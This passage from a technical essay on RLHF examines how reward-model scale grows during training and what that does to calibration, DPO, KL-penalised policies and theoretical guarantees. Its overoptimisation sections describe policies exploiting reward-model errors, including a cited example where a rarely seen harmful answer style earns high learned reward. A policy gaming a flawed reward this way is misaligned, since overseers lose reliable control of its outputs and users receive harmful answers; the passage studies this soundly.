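The model usually gave a label a higher probability after training on it. How clearly people preferred the winning response was a dominant predictor of the probability on training pairs, but it had little effect on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the model lowers its loss by widening margins on pairs that are already easy. The optimisation view predicts this kind of growth, which brings little benefit on new pairs.

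It is still surprising that the easy pairs stand out, because the prediction error is largest on the difficult ones. On PRISM, part of the effect comes from the training loss, which used the gap between the user's ratings. The loss on Community didn't use this gap, but the pattern still appeared. Xie and colleagues' distance effect may contribute, if responses of very different quality also tend to be further apart in the network.

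Memorisation was also incomplete. Some PRISM pairs kept moderate probabilities whether or not they were in the training set, including pairs of answers to politically charged questions, where the preferred answer depends on the user's views. A network that had fitted every label confidently would have given all its training labels probabilities near 1. The moderate probabilities are consistent with the early-stopping view that ordinary runs end well before every margin is large.

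The study's estimates are noisy because they rely on five held-out models per pair, and the links it finds between memorisation and features of the data are only correlations, as Verhoeven and colleagues point out. A rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Calibration across released models

If rewards routinely grew too large, released reward models should be overconfident, and accurate models might be as overconfident as poor ones. Thies and colleagues tested calibration on RewardBench 2 by converting each model's rewards for the four responses to a prompt into probabilities. They divided e^r for each response by the sum of e^r over all four, so the result is sensitive to the scale of the rewards.

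The link they found between calibration and accuracy suggests that models that rank well usually also have a sensible reward scale in practice. But the released models differ in their base model, training data and training length, and a better base model could improve both accuracy and calibration. The comparison doesn't show what happens when the same model trains for longer. It also uses prompts with a known best answer, whereas runaway margins are most harmful on pairs where people disagree. Anthropic's well-calibrated helpfulness models are more direct evidence, but they had trained for only about one epoch.

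### The missing experiment

None of these studies tracks one reward model's margins over many epochs while also measuring its calibration against known preference probabilities. A study that did both would need pairs with, say, 20 human labels each. One run would train on a single label per pair and another on the share of ten labels favouring each response, with the same network, learning rate and number of steps. Both would be tested on the other ten labels and on pairs neither had seen. On contested pairs, the second run's margins should level off, while the first run's should keep rising if the optimisation view is right about networks of this size.

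The second run would also have more information, so a better result wouldn't prove that growth is harmful. To isolate the effect of scale, researchers could divide all the rewards from each saved version of the first model by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on a separate set of pairs, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the population loss then returns to its best earlier value, the damage came from the scale alone. In the example with ten comparisons, dividing the final shared weight of 2.29 by 2.7 restores the correct value of 0.85. If the loss stays high, training has distorted the ranking or the relative sizes of the margins, and shrinking the rewards won't repair it. Researchers could then train policies on the original and the rescaled rewards to measure how much the scale harms them in use.

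The same set-up could compare the sum-to-zero penalty with a penalty on the average squared reward, alongside a plain Bradley-Terry run on the same data. The sum-to-zero penalty fixes only the level of the rewards, while the squared-reward penalty also limits the margins, so comparing them would separate the two effects.

A cheaper version needs no new human labels. Hong and colleagues' design would work if a Bradley-Terry reward model stood in for people and each label were drawn at random from its predicted probabilities, instead of always going to the higher-scoring response. Zhu and colleagues generated their labels this way. The method would make the true probabilities known for every pair, and a model with 1 billion parameters could be trained for dozens of epochs at modest cost.

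## What reward size does to the trained policy and to proofs about it

Until someone runs those experiments, the best guide to how reward size affects a policy is the formula for the policy that RLHF aims at. For a single prompt, RLHF maximises the average of r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from the policy π. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds the solution by rewriting this objective as a KL divergence. Let

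π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

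The rewards enter this formula only as r/β. Multiplying every reward by c therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. For two responses with margin m, training multiplies the starting odds by e^(m/β). The table shows the effect at β = 1 on a response A that competes with one alternative.

| Margin of A | A's final probability if it starts at 50% | If it starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
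| 0.85 | 70% | 0.2% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 9% |
| 9.2 | 99.99% | 91% |

If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the policy chooses A exactly as often as the reward model predicts people would. An overconfident reward model then produces an equally overconfident policy. Another danger, shown in the last column, is that a large enough margin can make the policy favour a response the starting model almost never wrote.

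For a pair with one label, e^m grows roughly in proportion to training time under gradient flow. Training the reward model ten times as long therefore multiplies the policy's odds by 10^(1/β), which is 10 at β = 1 and ten billion at β = 0.1.

As the rewards grow, the best policy approaches the one that would be best without a KL penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes that policy, which gives probability 1 to the response with the highest reward, even if 30% of people prefer a different one. The survey calls this preference collapse and cites evidence that it most affects groups with little representation in the preference data.

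### When the scale is harmless

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on its scale. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the policy writes n responses and the one with the highest reward is chosen, so only the ranking matters. In reinforcement learning, a developer who knows that all the rewards are c times too large can multiply β by c to restore the original optimum. This also makes the objective c times larger, so plain gradient steps grow by the same factor, though Adam cancels most of this increase.

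A third option is to normalise the rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. GRPO in its usual form subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 and rewards of 10, 0, 0, 0 both become 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. RLOO in effect subtracts only the mean, which preserves the scale of the rewards.

None of these remedies corrects uneven growth. Suppose a reward model gives 1.5 for a correct answer and 0.85 for citing a source, so a correct answer without a source scores higher than a wrong answer with one. If further training raises the weight on sources to 2.29, as in the ten-comparison example, and leaves the weight on correctness at 1.5, the wrong answer scores higher. Best-of-n then picks it, and neither changing β nor normalising rewards within the group can reverse the order.

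Uneven growth can also harm the policy when the ranking of responses stays the same. Suppose 70% of people prefer the better response on each of two prompts, and the reward model's margins are 4.6 on the first prompt and 0.85 on the second. Raising β to 5.4 makes the policy choose the better response 70% of the time on the first prompt, but only 54% of the time on the second. Group normalisation handles this case because it rescales each prompt separately, but it can't repair distortions within a prompt. It turns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the top reward grows to 10, the normalised values become 1.41, −0.59 and −0.82, so training now discourages the middle response about three-quarters as strongly as the worst one.

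### The KL penalty in direct preference optimisation

DPO rearranges the same formula to get a reward from a policy. Since r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z, any policy π has an implicit reward of β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The Z term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that this reward is undefined for responses that π₀ never produces and poorly calibrated for those it rarely produces.

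Azar and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in this scheme fails when preferences are most one-sided. If people always prefer y to y′, the best-fitting reward margin is infinite, and the optimal policy gives y′ zero probability for any finite β. The penalty weakens as preferences approach that extreme. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, keeping the trained policy at 80% on the preferred one requires a β of 1 when 80% of people prefer it, 3.3 when 99% do and 6.6 when 99.99% do.

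The cause is that reward is measured on a log-odds scale. Raising a response's win rate from 50% to 70% adds 0.85 to its reward margin, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.57%. RLHF and DPO give the two improvements equal value.

With few labels, the problem affects ordinary preferences too. If 80% of people prefer y to y′, three labels on the pair are unanimous 52% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. A single label favours y′ one time in five, and the optimal policy for that dataset then never produces y, the response most people prefer. Jiang and colleagues' statement that preferences are deterministic in most cases is true of the recorded labels, but not necessarily of people's preferences.

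In theory, standard RLHF has the same flaw as DPO because it has the same optimum. Azar and colleagues think an underfitted reward model, whose rewards stay finite, protects RLHF in practice. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model. Calandriello and colleagues repeat this point.

The argument about the optimum is correct, but Azar and colleagues offer the claim about underfitting as an observation and don't test it, since their experiments compare DPO with IPO. The word "underfitted" is also slightly misleading, because Anthropic's early helpfulness models matched people's actual preferences very well even though their rewards fell far short of infinite. The protection seems to come from stopping early, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can stop DPO early too. In practice, the comparison depends on how far each method gets before training ends.

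### Two later replies on DPO

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, find that DPO can fail even when rewards are finite. DPO matches RLHF if the policy can represent every possible distribution over responses. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some implicit reward functions. DPO picks the one that best fits the comparisons, giving the most weight to the comparisons that occur most often.

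Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces the responses in the proportions e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its implicit rewards therefore always have the form (a, −a, 0), up to a constant, with a = βθ. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, whose true margin is 1. DPO sets a = 1, which fits those comparisons perfectly and gives the best response the lowest reward. At β = 1, starting from a uniform policy, the results are:

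| Policy | First response (true reward 1) | Second (2) | Third (0) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.42 |

This happens even though data is unlimited and training exactly reaches a finite optimum, so a finite optimum doesn't guarantee a good policy. If most comparisons had been between the first two responses, DPO would have moved in the right direction.

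Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the data an extra variable that can absorb the part of the reward the policy can't express. A penalty keeps these variables to directions that wouldn't change the RLHF solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. The original model scored 25.4%, and training raised this to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO still has no finite optimum on pairs with one label each, because the policy's log-ratios can grow without limit.

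The second reply concerns β, which has two roles, as Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. In the optimum, β is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the annotators' noise (a scale that standard practice sets to 1). During training, it also multiplies the gradient. If h is the log-ratio gap between the two responses, the slope of DPO's loss with respect to h is −β · σ(−βh), which is −β/2 at the start. Lowering β is meant to let the policy move further, but it also makes every plain gradient step smaller.

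Kruzhilov models the end of training as the point where this slope falls below some tolerance g, which stands for gradient noise, a shrinking learning rate and limited time together. Solving β · σ(−βh) = g gives

h = (1/β) · log(β/g − 1)

if β is above 2g. Below that, the policy doesn't move at all. The table uses g = 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated from experiments.

| β | Implicit reward margin βh at the end | Log-ratio gap h |
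|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0028 | 1.3 | 464 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 51 |

The policy moves furthest at an intermediate β of about 4.6g. Experiments that trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent showed this pattern. Among the four values of β tested, the final KL divergence per token peaked at 0.83 with β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest β, the policy hardly left its starting point. Adam hides part of the effect, but training with Adam also stalled at very small values of β.

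This makes Azar and colleagues' argument more realistic. When one response in a pair always wins, β does not affect the optimum, but it strongly affects where a finite run ends because it changes the speed of training. Kruzhilov's proposed loss has the same optimum as DPO but removes β from the size of the gradient. As β goes to zero, the loss becomes linear in h and has no lower bound, and Kruzhilov recommends that limit only with caution.

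### Larger rewards can speed up training

A reward model can also separate responses too little. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the reward over the responses the current policy is likely to write. If these responses all get nearly the same reward, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

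A policy with only two possible responses shows why. If it chooses response A with probability p, and A's reward exceeds the other's by a margin m, the average reward rises with the log-odds of A at a rate of p(1 − p)m. At p = 0.5, this rate is 0.21 for a margin of 0.85 and 1.15 for a margin of 4.6. If the policy chooses A only once in a thousand tries, the rate is just 0.005 even with the larger margin.

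Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Multiplying all rewards by 8 multiplies the variance by 64 and cuts this lower bound to a quarter. They therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on a common scale, so that the remaining differences in variance reflect how well each model separates the policy's responses.

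They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. ArmoRM supplied the labels and served as the true reward. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that keeps the same ranking but has smaller reward differences between likely responses. The table shows three of the five models and both versions of the true reward.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
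|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Policies with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly under the compressed reward than under less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative sign doesn't mean accuracy is harmful in general. An average of variance and accuracy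 predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Variance also depends on the policy, and in a second set of experiments the best reward model differed between policies. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise correspondingly.

Growing margins can therefore help a policy learn faster if they grow on the kinds of responses the policy writes, but growth on other kinds may slow learning. For example, if a developer divides all rewards by a single standard deviation, a few very large margins on easy pairs increase that standard deviation and shrink every other reward difference.

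### Overoptimisation

The advantage of a high-variance but imperfect reward model didn't last. Razin and colleagues found that with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under such models and sometimes fell. This is overoptimisation, in which the policy's reward from the model keeps rising while people, or a proxy for them, rate its responses lower.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurements in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold reward first rose as the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, then declined. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no simple rule for its effect.

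Aouad and colleagues proposed such a rule in September 2026. With M comparisons, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K). In their model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Two limits then apply to any policy:

1. A policy that moves K away from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards gains at most K/t + ts²/2, for every positive t. The best choice of t turns this into s√(2K).
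2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. If a fraction p of responses would be suitable answers to a given prompt, about 2pM compared responses are available, and the best of them is on average at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

For 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second limit is 3.6s, and moving the policy by more than about 6.4 nats can't raise it. With ten times as much data, the limit rises by only 17% and the useful divergence rises to 8.7 nats. The assumption of independent rewards is crude, because real reward models generalise through shared features and p has to represent all of that generalisation.

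The experiments support the slow growth with data. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on them. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, which was not significantly different from √log M. The two larger models gave stronger evidence for the square root. When the labels were drawn at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, a third of them differed from the gold ranking, and the fits became somewhat worse but kept the same shape.

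Overoptimisation happens because the reward model ranks some responses wrongly and a strongly optimised policy finds them. Reward size isn't the root cause, since overoptimisation also occurs with best-of-n, which ignores scale. But reward size does change how much optimisation a given β allows. If the starting policy's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best policy has a divergence of K = s²/(2β²). Doubling the reward scale therefore quadruples the divergence at the same β. It would be safer to choose K first, based on the amount of data, and then set β to s/√(2K).

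*Reinforcement Learning* mentions a result that replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty makes preference optimisation provably robust to overoptimisation. With a penalty of β/2 times the chi-squared divergence, the ratio π/π₀ grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. For β = 1, a response with an initial probability of 0.1% and a margin of 9.2 ends at 1%, compared with 91% under the KL penalty. Between two equally likely responses, however, the chi-squared penalty is weaker than the KL penalty, and a margin of 2 is enough to reduce the lower-reward response's probability to zero.

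### Low reward error and high regret

A reward model can have a very low average error and still produce a bad policy. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, work out when this can happen. They measure a policy's regret, its shortfall in true reward, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

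Any distribution that covers every possible response is safe if the average error ε is small enough, but the required ε can be very small. In a problem with one prompt and one response to choose, the guarantee requires ε, measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards, to be below about 0.7 · L times the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a million and L is 0.1, ε must be below 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues prove that no condition of this form can improve on theirs by more than a factor of √2.

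For a fixed ε, the distribution is unsafe if some bad policy uses only responses that together make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can give those responses the highest reward and be right everywhere else, and its average error will barely change. Fluri and colleagues describe a chatbot that refuses harmful requests in ordinary language, but whose reward model has almost never seen harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 100 such non-overlapping styles, then in any dataset at least one makes up no more than 1% of the data, so at ε = 0.01 no dataset is safe.

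They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty and data from the starting policy. Suppose a harmful response has a starting probability of one in a million. For the trained policy to write it 90% of the time at β = 1, its learned reward must exceed that of the other responses by about 16. This adds only 0.000016 to the average error in the rewards. The required margin grows with the logarithm of the response's rarity, while the response's share of the data shrinks in direct proportion, so a rarer response can become this likely with a smaller average error.

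Reward size matters here because the harmful response needs a very large margin. If the reward model's margins could never exceed 4, the trained policy would give the same response a probability of at most about 0.005%. A mislabelled pair with no finite optimum puts no such limit on the margin. If the harmful response won its only comparison by mistake, plain gradient flow would need a time of about nine million to reach a margin of 16, but the idealised Adam described earlier would take only 160,000 steps of size 0.0001. Limiting the rewards helps only if β is not too small relative to the limit.

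Fluri and colleagues describe their results as a worst-case analysis and as weak evidence about current systems. They show that a bad reward model with low error exists, but don't estimate how likely training is to produce it. Networks generalise from similar responses, which will often prevent such errors. But without an argument about that generalisation, low test error doesn't show that a policy is safe.

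### What a theorem about reward learning should state

Anyone who wants to apply a theorem about reward learning to a real reward model needs to know five things:

1. Which loss it concerns, including whether that is the training loss or the population loss.
2. Whether any finite rewards attain the minimum of that loss.
3. What bound it places on the rewards, and what keeps the fitted rewards within the bound.
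4. Which responses the comparisons must cover, compared with those that the policy might produce.
5. When training stops, and with which optimiser.

Papers often leave the second item implicit. Liu and colleagues, for example, introduce the estimated reward as the function r that maximises the likelihood of the labels. No maximiser exists if r can be any function and every pair has one label. They then turn to a linear model, for which a maximiser may exist.

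Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved one of the first guarantees for RLHF. Their reward is a weighted sum of d known, fixed features, and the weight vector has a length of at most B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the root-mean-square error of the fitted margins on the n collected pairs is at most

C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

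where C depends on B, because the loss is nearly flat at large margins. With 4,096 features and InstructGPT's 198,000 pairs, the square root is about 0.14.

A greedy policy, which always chooses the response with the highest estimated reward, can fail however much data there is. For every n above 1, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem in which its average shortfall is at least 0.1. The greedy policy tends to choose responses that few comparisons cover, since their estimates are the most likely to be far too high. Pessimistic maximum likelihood overfitted in the later simulations for iterative data smoothing, but it does better here because the limit B keeps every estimate finite. Its shortfall goes to zero at the rate above if the comparisons cover the features of good responses.

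The second theorem is Luo and colleagues' result on deep networks. They convert its bound on reward error, described earlier, into a bound on the regret of the greedy policy. Without further assumptions, regret is at most a constant times the cube root of the average squared error, so the squared error must fall eightfold to halve the bound. The bound improves if the best response on most prompts is clearly better than the alternatives, because small errors then rarely change which response ranks first. In the extreme case, the bound is proportional to the squared error.

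This clear-preference condition is in tension with the bound on the rewards, because the condition favours pairs on which far more than half of people agree, while the constants in the proof get worse as agreement approaches 100%. The theorem is therefore most useful for preferences that are clear but far from unanimous, such as 80% majorities.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
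| Loss | Bradley-Terry training loss, with a linear reward on fixed features | Training loss for Bradley-Terry and similar models, with a deep network |
| Is the minimum attained? | Yes, because the weights can't be longer than B | The theorem assumes so |
| Reward bound | Follows from B and the size of the features | True rewards have a finite range, and the proof needs the fitted rewards to stay in it |
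| Coverage | For the policy guarantee, the comparisons must cover the features of good responses | On every prompt, the comparisons must link the same finite set of responses |
| Stopping rule | None, since the theorem concerns the exact minimiser | None, since the theorem concerns the exact minimiser |

Neither theorem covers the usual way of training a reward model. Zhu and colleagues say they fix the features for simplicity, although InstructGPT's training adjusted them. Their result would apply to a final layer trained on frozen features with an enforced limit B on its weights. Without that limit, training on separable data eventually pushes the weights past any B, and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem of Luo and colleagues is even further from practice, because it describes an exact minimiser, and none exists for a network that can fit every label. The early-stopping theorem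 of Wu, Bartlett and colleagues specifies when training ends and needs no bound on the fitted rewards, but it covers only linear models and bounds the population loss, not a policy's regret.

Both theorems also concern greedy policies, which don't depend on the scale of the rewards. A theorem about policies trained with a KL penalty would have to specify β as well, because an error of 1 in a margin multiplies the policy's odds by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.
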